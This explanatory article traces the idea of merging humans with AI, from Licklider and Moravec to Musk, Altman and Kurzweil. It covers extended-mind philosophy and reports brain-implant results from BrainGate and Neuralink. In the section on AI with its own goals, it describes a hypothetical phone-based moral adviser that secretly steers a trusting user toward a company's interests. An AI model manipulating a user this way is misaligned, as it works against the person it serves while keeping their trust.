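# Merging humans with AI: brain-computer interfaces, transhumanist promises and the risk of obsolescence

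## The proposal that humans should merge with AI

Some technologists and philosophers propose that humans should merge with artificial intelligence (AI), joining their brains to AI systems through implants or other biotechnology so closely that the AI does part of a person's thinking. Advocates usually offer this as an answer to superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine as early as 1965, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes him in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can. He concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

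The proposal also has roots in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. A transhumanist might want a larger memory or an ageless body even if no AI threatened to overtake humanity. Other people might want to merge with AI only as a defence against being overtaken. People who have argued for merging often have both motives.

### Brain-computer interfaces

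Advocates most often have in mind the brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns brain activity into commands for a machine, stimulates the brain with signals from a machine, or does both.

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses. To record, or read, brain activity, a device picks up those pulses with sensors and passes them to a decoder, software that translates them into an intended movement, letter or word. A person whose hands are paralysed can then move a cursor by thinking of moving it. To write to the brain, a device stimulates neurons, for instance with a small current, so that the brain receives a signal that did not come through the eyes, ears or skin. A device can do one without the other. Someone who steers a cursor with a device that only reads still looks at the screen to see where it went, and an AI running on that computer reaches the person only through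 the ordinary senses. Engineers speak of a closed loop when a device reads the brain and changes the brain or its input in response.

Devices also differ in how they get near the neurons. Implanted ones put electrodes inside the skull. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, an Arizona man paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes lie right against the neurons, and a coin-sized unit sends their signals wirelessly to a computer.

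The familiar non-surgical device is a cap of electrodes on the scalp, which picks up the blurred activity of very many neurons through the skull. Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto, hopes to get closer to the neurons without an operation. As Alexei Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, the user would inhale charged nanoparticles like an allergy spray. Magnetic coils in a cap or headset would then control the particles inside the brain to stimulate neurons in a chosen area or read their activity. Oreskovic calls the approach nonsurgical but "still quite invasive".

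Arbaugh's implant is an example of restoration. It aims to give back an ability he lost to injury, that of using a computer without a stick held in his mouth. Enhancement would give a healthy person an ability beyond the normal human range. In a merger, AI would take over part of a person's thinking, which neither a faster link to a computer nor a better memory requires. Public discussion often treats these three ideas as one. Vance, for example, presents Arbaugh as the start of what people in Silicon Valley call "the Merge", when human and artificial intelligence become one.

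### From Licklider to Kurzweil

People hoped for a close union of humans and computers before any brain implant could move a cursor. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) modelled this union on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other to survive. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He thought a computer could do these chores while a person was still thinking, and that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

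Licklider wrote of brains and computers "coupled together very tightly", but all the equipment he asked for was outside the head: shared computers, better memory, better programming languages and better means of input and output. He valued symbiosis for the interim and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. By Licklider's count, that left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

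In *Mind Children* (1988) and *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec tried to estimate when the interim would end. He started with the retina, whose million output fibres each deliver about ten results a second. A computer program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise multiplier, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain. Computing power had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, and at that pace a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

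Hans Moravec proposed that humans respond to the coming machines by becoming machines themselves. In a scene that later writers still argue over, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Philosophers call the step-by-step substitution of artificial parts for brain tissue gradual replacement. In Moravec's scene it ends in uploading, which means copying or moving a mind from a brain to a computer.

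Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, used the word "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the world stop working. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought computers might bring it about by themselves, but he also described a route he called intelligence amplification. In this route, people keep their biological brains, and better interfaces and networks make people and computers jointly superhuman. He thought it was very likely the easier of the two, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

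Most of the projects Vinge recommended were mundane, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software for group work, and the internet as a joint human and machine tool. He also recommended work on direct links to the brain. He thought a link of only 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and that its designers might not need to choose the target neurons precisely, since people learn flexibly. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones looked far harder. Vinge suggested that such a channel might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

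The inventor Ray Kurzweil, now a principal researcher at Google, gave dates for these possibilities. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he expected machine intelligence to match human intelligence within 25 years, and tiny robots in the body and brain to bring about an "intimate merger". Fortune (2013) asked him when the average person would have a brain connected to computers. He answered that phones and search engines already extend the brain, and gave the 2030s as the date. Devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and link it to remote computers in the cloud. They would extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, on which reasoning and language depend.

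Kurzweil told Science Friday that he still expects that by 2029 AI will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to seem human, and that he is "sticking with" 2045 for the singularity. He uses that word differently from Vinge. According to TIME, his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the singularity as the moment when humans merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and become much smarter. PC Gamer, citing his interview with the Guardian, reports that he expects intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045.

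### The present proponents

Musk presented the idea to government leaders at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that he expected "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" and said it was mostly a matter of bandwidth, the speed of the connection between the brain and a digital version of oneself. He said a fast interface might achieve a symbiosis of human and machine that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a very capable AI doing what people want, and the usefulness problem is what purpose people have once machines do most things better. The slogan that people must merge or become irrelevant is a shortened form of how reporters interpreted the talk; Space.com's *Cyborg Future?*, for example, paraphrased Musk as saying that humans would need to evolve to remain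 relevant. The organisers' account, the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), presents merging as one potential path, among his concerns about regulation and mass unemployment.

Musk's tone is more urgent in an interview with the television programme "Axios on HBO", which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises under the claim that humans must merge with machines. He called symbiosis with AI the "long-term aspiration" of Neuralink, guessed that it would take about a decade, and described the means as a chip and a bunch of tiny wires in the skull. He also spoke of restoring lost abilities by bypassing severed spinal cords and curing the memory loss of old age. He argued that phones and computers already add a layer to human cognition, so people are in a sense part of the way to symbiosis.

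Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and later a co-founder of the brain-interface company Merge Labs, argues in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that the merge "has already started". He writes that phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. As people improve the algorithms, the algorithms also change people, a process he calls co-evolution. He uses "merge" broadly, and says it might involve electrodes in the brain or might mean that everyone becomes "really close friends with a chatbot".

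Altman argues for merging with AI because he expects two species to fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thinks a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", since it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. He considers superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces inevitable unless humanity destroys itself first. In his view, humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman calls for worldwide coordination, which he expects to be slow.

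In September 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision advisor to Subsense and told the audience at its Palo Alto headquarters that the ultimate aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain. He thinks external devices slow down people's access to AI. The nasal route fits his long-held preference for nanobots over surgery. Subsense (2026) quotes a 2003 statement in which he called nanobots a "significant improvement" on surgically installed implants. The company is still far from achieving what he forecasts. It has raised $27 million, is doing preclinical work that includes experiments on mice, and had only a non-functional mock-up of its cap to show, according to Oreskovic. It plans a medical product first, then a consumer one.

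### Promises and fears

Advocates of merging promise several things, and a person could believe any of them without the others. The promise that people will stay relevant is closest to Musk's worry about usefulness. In Dubai he said he thought a universal basic income would have to replace lost wages. He called it a much harder question how people would find meaning if nobody needed their labour. Moravec had applied the same worry to understanding, writing that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines describe their discoveries in "baby-talk".

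Advocates give different reasons why merging might be safer. Altman hopes that a merge would mean humans and AI were no longer on opposing sides. Musk's hope is about how power is spread among people. He told Axios that he wanted to democratise intelligence so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it in purely digital form. Vinge had looked to intelligence amplification for a safer route to the Singularity but was left unsure. He said only that it might give people more options, and he passed on a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

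The older transhumanist promise is to transcend biology, and it doesn't depend on competition with AI. Moravec imagines uploaded people who think a thousand times faster, travel between planets as laser signals and keep backup copies in case of accidents. Kurzweil, in Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, describes evolution as a spiritual process that moves towards creativity, love and intelligence, and presents a larger neocortex as the next step.

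Some of the fears come from the same writers. One is that merged people would lose their individuality. Moravec presented this as good news. He expected copies of a person, and different people too, to pool their memories until each remembered mostly what had happened to others and "life, death, and identity" lost their present meaning. Vinge was more ambivalent. He wrote that a future in which pieces of an ego can be copied and merged resembles humanity's happiest dreams from one angle and something close to his worst case from another. He doubted that ideas of good and evil built around separate minds would still apply.

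The other fear is obsolescence, when people are no longer needed, competitive or supported because something newer does the job better. Licklider saw a mild form of it in 1960 in military and industrial systems where the remaining operators did whatever could not feasibly be automated and were "there more to help than to be helped". Vinge expected an ever smaller elite to do the truly productive work. Musk's version is the starkest. He said humans could end up like the other primates, which humans pushed into zoos and shrinking patches of jungle after becoming much smarter than them.

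Merging is supposed to prevent that, but Moravec thought half-measures would fail. A genetically improved human would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", held back by protein and slow neurons. A human brain in a robot body would still have the brain's limited and fixed intelligence, which he considered the biggest handicap. The surgeon he imagined therefore removes the whole brain.

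## What counts as merging with a machine

Altman would count a close friendship with a chatbot as a merge, while Moravec imagined a surgeon who replaces the whole brain. The word "merge" covers both, so an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for the other. The table therefore separates five degrees of joining, using the example of a woman who wants a friend's address.

| Degree | How she gets the address | Test for having reached it |
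|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | She looks it up in a directory. | The device gives her a result, but she remembers and reasons as before. |
| Relying on it as part of memory or reasoning | She no longer memorises addresses, because her phone always has them. | The device regularly does a job that her memory or reasoning would otherwise do, and she trusts it. |
| Controlling it by brain signals | She thinks of saying the friend's name, and the address appears on a screen. | The command comes from recorded brain activity and bypasses her muscles. |
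| Having it supply thoughts, memories or perceptions | An implant stimulates her neurons, and the address comes to mind. | The content reaches her without passing through her eyes, ears or skin. |
| Having it replace brain tissue | An artificial part does the work of the tissue that stored the address. | The tissue no longer does the job, so she has nothing to fall back on if the part fails. |

People don't have to pass through these degrees in order. Noland Arbaugh controls a cursor with brain signals, but the cursor does none of his thinking, and someone with no implant may depend on a phone far more than he does. Vinge's proposed link to the optic nerve would supply perceptions directly even if it carried only pictures from a camera. A merger requires the AI to do part of the person's thinking. Brain control alone therefore never counts as a merger, and an implant that supplies content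 counts only if an AI did the thinking behind that content.

The disputed case is a person who relies heavily on a phone. If part of that person's mind is already outside their head, mergers may be common today and need no surgery.

### The extended mind

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make the best-known argument that minds can reach outside the head. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape fits a slot. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit, so pressing it helps them think.

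Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be as much a part of the player's thinking as ordinary mental rotation. Pressing a button to make the computer rotate the shape involves the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens outside the head.

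Clark and Chalmers then extend their argument from thinking to belief, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler calls more contentious. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

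Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it in the past. They are less sure that belief requires past endorsement, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception.

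Two of Clark and Chalmers's replies to objections bear directly on implants. Inga's brain probably has a much faster link to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. But they imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her brain, and say that she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle for the information and got mixed results. To the objection that Otto has to see the address, they reply that the Terminator of the films sees his memories displayed in front of him and still remembers. On this account, giving an already easy-to-use device a faster or more natural-feeling connection does not make it part of the mind.

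In proposing the extended mind thesis, Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone, so Otto's notebook could hold some of his beliefs without any of his consciousness. A footnote in their paper explains that their names appear in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, with Clark first.

### Coupled to a mind or part of one

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician". They accuse Clark of confusing being coupled to something with being part of it. The neurons that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto could use his notebook constantly and trust it completely without the notebook becoming part of his memory.

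Adams and Aizawa say that deciding what belongs to a mind requires a theory of what makes a process count as thinking. They propose that thinking must involve content that does not get its meaning from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and the words in Otto's notebook also depend on such agreement, but a thought about a tree does not. They also hold that brains and tools process information on different principles. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what thinking is.

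The charge of confusion is not entirely fair to the 1998 argument, which rests on the role the notebook entry plays and not just on how often Otto uses it. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind makes this mistake. The deeper disagreement is over functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) applies this view to AI systems that work in the background of daily life, and challenges sceptics either to reject functionalism or to name what such a system lacks. To qualify, the system would have to do the same job as the mental function, adapt to the user as the user adapts to it, and be causally coupled to the user. But the paper claims only that the preconditions are observable, and relies on long-term studies to confirm the rest.

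Some of the evidence against the thesis is also out of date. Adams and Aizawa pointed out that brains can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while personal computers and mobile phones could not. Computers and phones now do both, though they may work on different principles from the brain. It also remains open whether their symbols have any meaning that people did not give them.

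### Trusting a generative AI

Clark discussed these systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that they can in principle be components of an extended mind. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that stop this outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I." New Scientist reports that he worries they will be vulnerable if the services become unavailable.

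Otto does not check his notebook, but a sensible person checks what a language model produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) therefore concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". It also identifies automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail. A user who stops checking comes closer to meeting Clark's conditions but gets worse results. Users could avoid this problem only if the AI deserved the kind of trust that people place in their own memories.

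### Enhancement and amplification

A device can be useful without being part of anyone's mind. Erler and Müller (2023) note in *AI as IA* that a calculator gives the right answer to a hard multiplication but does not improve its user's mathematical ability, because it does the multiplication for them. It amplifies what the person gets done, but to enhance the person, a device would have to change how that person functions. The paper's term "intellectual augmentation" covers both amplification and enhancement, so it includes an interface that stimulates the brain to improve concentration and one that alerts people when their attention wanders, though only the first clearly changes how the brain works.

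Taking a device away doesn't show whether it enhanced the person or only served as an external aid. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as an external aid whose removal takes away all of its benefit, or even more, since the person's own ability may have weakened in the meantime. But the benefit of a brain stimulator might also vanish when someone switches it off. The question is whether the person's own functioning is better while the device is working, and the answer depends on what counts as the person. If Otto's notebook is part of Otto, a calculator might be part of its user, and then it would enhance them. Erler and Müller accept that the extended mind thesis could challenge their distinction, though they call the thesis controversial.

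### Four cases

Most smartphone use is tool use. A phone comes closest to Otto's notebook when it holds appointments or addresses that its owner entered and never doubts. Clark and Chalmers thought that certain computer files might qualify as part of a person's beliefs but that the internet would usually fail several of their criteria. Most of Altman's examples are of influence. A social media feed that changes a person's mood has influenced their mind, as an advertisement can, without doing any of their thinking.

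It is harder to say whether a close friendship with a chatbot counts as merging. Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs, and a chatbot that remembers its user's life could do the same. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes later versions of the thesis in which a tool need not do what a brain does, as long as it complements the brain in a process that would be different without it. Someone who works out what they think by talking to a chatbot every evening might meet that standard. But friendship alone is not enough, because in the conditions that Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark gives other people's opinions as an example of something one would normally scrutinise, unlike one's own memories.

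*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that people who rely on a chatbot are often best placed to give the evidence needed to tell whether it extends their mind or is only a harmful dependency. It also argues that anyone who disrupts the setup a person uses to reason owes them a justification, even if the AI only supported their thinking and was not part of their mind. A chatbot can therefore matter a great deal to its user without having merged with them.

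The third case is a Neuralink prototype. On 29 October 2026 the company described a 72-hour session at the home of a participant in VOICE, its trial for people who have lost their speech. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* lists eight functions that the engineers prototyped there. In one of them, the man thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent built on Grok, the AI from Musk's xAI, carries it out autonomously on the computer. GSMinfo's *Neuralink дозволила людині розмовляти телефоном силою думки* explains that the system recognises signals connected with the attempt to form particular words, rather than reading arbitrary thoughts.

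According to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026), the prototype illustrates how to increase the bandwidth between brains and computers. The participant gives the command with his brain, but the rest is ordinary tool use. A person who can speak could give a computer the same command aloud, and the participant still has to look at or listen to the result. For someone who cannot speak or move, this could restore a great deal of independence. But the participant hands the work over to Grok, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call outsourcing, so Otto's notebook has a better claim to be part of a mind than this agent does. Grok came closer to an implant user's own thinking when it drafted some of his replies on social media, as t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reported in 2025. The evidence for brain control is also thin. Chip.pl's *Neuralink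 połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that one participant tested the new functions and that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

A final hypothetical case is an implant that sends a question to an AI and stimulates the brain so that the answer feels like a memory. This device would supply thoughts directly, and most people would probably call it a merger, but the feeling of remembering does little to show that it is one. Clark and Chalmers hold that how a memory feels has no bearing on whether it is a belief, and Adams and Aizawa would ask how the implant processes information, regardless of where it is. The person may have gained knowledge without gaining any ability to reason, as when someone "remembers" the product of two large numbers without having multiplied them.

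The implant would also make answers hard to doubt, because people seldom check their memories. Users would automatically endorse the answers, whether or not they were true. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe new information if someone tampered with his notebook, but gave no firm answer. With this implant, every answer would be new information that someone else's system had installed.

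None of the four cases replaces brain tissue. Moravec's surgery does, and it raises the separate question of whether the patient survives.

### Weak examples and strong conclusions

Proponents of merging usually cite tool use and reliance as evidence. Altman, Musk and Kurzweil all treat phones as a sign that the merger has begun, but their conclusions require much more than phone use. Humans and AI would have to stop being separate parties with separate interests to form the "one team" that Altman hopes for, and befriending a chatbot does not achieve that. Musk wants people to stay relevant as AI improves, so they would have to keep contributing something that the AI could not do as well without them. The Grok agent would presumably do its task equally well for someone who typed the request. Erler and Müller observe that Musk's reasons for wanting radical augmentation are much clearer than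 how it would happen.

Altman could reply that merging is gradual and therefore hard to notice, but this assumes that more of one degree of merging eventually produces the next. No amount of phone use puts an answer directly into someone's memory, and a better decoder for commands doesn't write anything to the brain. Proponents need separate evidence for each of these steps.

Under the broad definition, using phones and feeds already counts as merging, so people can judge the results so far. Altman writes that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist and that he is "angry and unhappy more often", which is poor evidence that merging puts people and machines on the same side.

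### An AI with goals of its own

A superintelligence, unlike Otto's notebook, might have goals. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider a lack of autonomy "crucial" if an AI is to extend a person and not merely collaborate with them. In their example, someone who gives a whole text to a translation system has outsourced the job, but someone who regularly works back and forth with the system, leaving it the easy passages and correcting its mistakes, has extended their own ability to translate, because they control the system and integrate its work into theirs.

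Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject this restriction. They argue that autonomous AI can also extend a person's thinking, and that an extension need not improve it. The interdependent couple seems to support them, since a husband with plans of his own could still hold some of his wife's beliefs by remembering things for her. But that would not make his wish to move to another city hers. An AI could be part of someone's memory in the same limited way and still have separate goals.

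Adams and Maher set a stricter condition. They say thinking spreads across a coupled system only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. It is hard to see how a person and an AI with conflicting goals could do that together.

Clark's conditions would not rule out such an AI. Erler and Müller imagine a man named Theodore who always has a moral adviser on his phone and accepts its advice without hesitation. On the extended mind thesis, one could say that he is reasoning when the adviser reasons. They also warn that a company might program an adviser to steer users towards the company's interests. If Theodore's adviser did this and he never noticed, he would still have easy access to it and trust it completely, so by Clark's conditions it would remain part of his mind while working against him.

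## What brain implants can do so far

Brain implants have mostly let people control devices with their brain signals. A smaller body of work has put perceptions or memories into the nervous system, and Moravec's layer-by-layer replacement of the brain remains a thought experiment. The recipients have been patients, and nearly all the results measure how much of a lost ability they regained.

### From neurons to words

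Casey Harrell, named in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, has one of the most fully described speech implants. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 he joined BrainGate2, an academic trial of implanted electrodes, and surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the speech muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system turns his attempts to speak into words.

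Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage dips sharply for about a millisecond, which engineers call a spike. Software filters out slow changes and the noise that neighbouring electrodes share, then counts a spike whenever a dip exceeds 4.5 times the electrode's usual fluctuation. It also measures the power of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. This gives two numbers for each of the 256 electrodes, or 512 in total, every 20 milliseconds.

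Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder, a neural network, converts these numbers into a probability for each of the 39 phonemes, or basic sounds, of American English, and for silence. The researchers trained it on sentences they knew Harrell had been trying to say. A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English usage. Words appear on a screen while Harrell is still trying to speak. When he stops, a large language model re-ranks the candidate sentences, and the wait for a final version is about 1.8 seconds. A synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness can then read it aloud.

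Because the language model favours likely English, the system's mistakes can be fluent. Harrell rated one of its sentences, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only mostly correct, which a listener could not have known from the wording. He therefore needs to check the output, and he corrects it by looking at buttons on the screen or moving a cursor. The language model does not think for him when it recovers the words he was attempting, but it could replace an unusual remark with a more predictable one if he let the error stand.

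Neuralink's N1 implant works on the same principle. According to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026), it has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, which Neuralink's robot positions to avoid blood vessels. Harrell's arrays, unlike Arbaugh's wireless implant, connect to a computer by wires through his skin.

Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, also records from the areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε!* (2026) describes how engineers trained the decoder for Kenneth Shock, a participant with ALS. He first spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally imagined saying them without moving. Even in the last stage he was deliberately forming words, so the decoder had a known type of signal to detect. Paradromics, an Austin company that makes the Connexus implant, says it has found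 distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant. If that result holds up, decoders might eventually work without any attempt to move, though silently composing a sentence is still a narrow part of thinking.

Other implants rest on the surface of the brain without piercing it. Their electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so losing a few neurons should matter less, as *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains. The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant independently at home for about seven years. Card and colleagues point out that the surface implants people have used at home relied on decoding clicks, which is slower than decoding attempted speech.

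### Why decoders stop working

A decoder learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intentions, but those patterns shift. Chip.pl explains that the recorded activity depends on the position of the electrodes and the state of the body, among other things, so a decoder that worked well last week may misread the same intention today. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the person goes through known movements or sentences so that the software can adjust.

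Harrell's system does most of this in the background. After five or six new sentences, it adjusts for that day. It uses about two thirds of new sentences for further training and the rest for testing. It adopts an updated decoder only if the update does better on the test. Harrell could choose to read up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day, but often needed few or none. More than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes 19 months after surgery.

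Neuralink's participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on calibration. In October 2026 the company reported that it had used more than 50,000 hours of their recordings to pretrain what it calls a foundation model, a general model that engineers can adapt to particular tasks. Most of the recordings weren't labeled with what the person intended. The model instead learned recurring patterns in the signals, and it converts noisy, shifting spikes into a more stable representation, so a decoder trained on that representation has to correct for less drift.

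Some participants went from ten minutes of calibration a day to ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and they don't describe the typical user.

Neuralink also wants new patients to benefit from other people's recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that engineers moved a model from one participant, P9, to another, P2, and left 99 per cent of its internal settings unchanged. The transferred model beat P2's existing decoder. But Chip.pl notes that models built on several people's pooled data have not yet improved the system in live use. The first participant supplied more than 9,000 of the 50,000 hours, so the data are less varied than the total suggests.

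Software can compensate for a changing signal only while there is a signal to record. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, some of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain tissue, leaving him with fewer working electrodes. Neuralink disclosed this in May 2024 and said that his performance improved after it changed how it processed the signals, according to Unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批* (2026). The better decoder restored Arbaugh's use of the device but did not fix the retracted threads.

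### Results with participants

More than 30 people in the United States, Canada and Britain have received Neuralink's implant. Most of the company's performance figures come from its own posts, while the academic groups have published theirs in peer-reviewed journals. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* summarises a BrainGate typing study that appeared in Nature Neuroscience in March 2026, and Card and colleagues published in Nature Medicine that June. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* reports Neuralink's speech results and also distinguishes company announcements from peer-reviewed work.

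| Task | Participants | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at home by attempted speech | One man with ALS | 56 words a minute on average over nearly two years; 92% of sentences at least mostly correct | Peer-reviewed: Card and colleagues |
| Typing by attempted finger movements | Two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury | Top speed of 22 words a minute with 1.6% word errors | Peer-reviewed: summary by Brown University |
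| Speech in Neuralink's VOICE trial | One participant | 75 words a minute with 5.8% word errors | Company claim: reported by El Español |
| Cursor control with Neuralink's implant | The record holder, P15 | 11.32 bits per second | Company claim: reported by Chip.pl |

Harrell's results are the best evidence that an implant can be useful in daily life. His previous methods, a head-controlled mouse and an expert interpreter, let him communicate at fewer than seven words a minute. With the implant he produced almost two million words, sent emails, joined video calls and kept a full-time job. He used it for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. Once the research team no longer had to attend, he used it on 364 of 397 days.

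The 92 per cent figure somewhat overstates the decoder's accuracy. Harrell judged 53.3 per cent of his sentences exactly right as they first appeared and corrected another 12.9 per cent himself. A further 26.1 per cent were "mostly correct", a category that included "very decision because you will see so many jokes". However, his standard for "correct" was strict, and he often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect result less likely. When he repeated prompted sentences aloud as best he could, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent at about 31 words a minute. Attempting them silently tired him less and raised his speed to about 50 words a minute, with 96.5 per cent accuracy.

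His system also has limits that a faster decoder wouldn't remove. A carer has to spend about 20 minutes connecting it each day, and the computers fill a wheeled rack that stays in the house. Card and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how well one man's results will carry over to other people.

The typing study used an ordinary QWERTY keyboard shown on a screen. Each letter corresponded to moving a particular finger up, down or into a curl. The two participants attempted these movements, and a language model cleaned up the resulting text. They needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the device, and both used it where they lived. MeteoWeb mentions that Neuralink volunteers have typed at up to 40 words a minute, a figure from the company's earlier reports.

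Neuralink's 75 words a minute would be the fastest of these speeds, but it was a peak reached within a week of starting training, which is a different kind of result from an average over hundreds of days. *«Телепатия»* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, notes that the company called the speed comparable to ordinary conversation without giving a direct comparison. Words a minute also doesn't measure delay. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !*, on the earlier demonstration with Shock, reported that the system still needed a few seconds to convert his signals into speech.

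The cursor record is based on how quickly and accurately a person selects targets. How this is calculated matters a great deal for the argument about bandwidth. Six Neuralink participants set personal bests with the new models, and three beat the company's previous record of 10.39 bits per second. Neuralink says the new record is better than most able-bodied people manage. ETV Bharat's report on the record (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked that comparison, and Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and counting methods.

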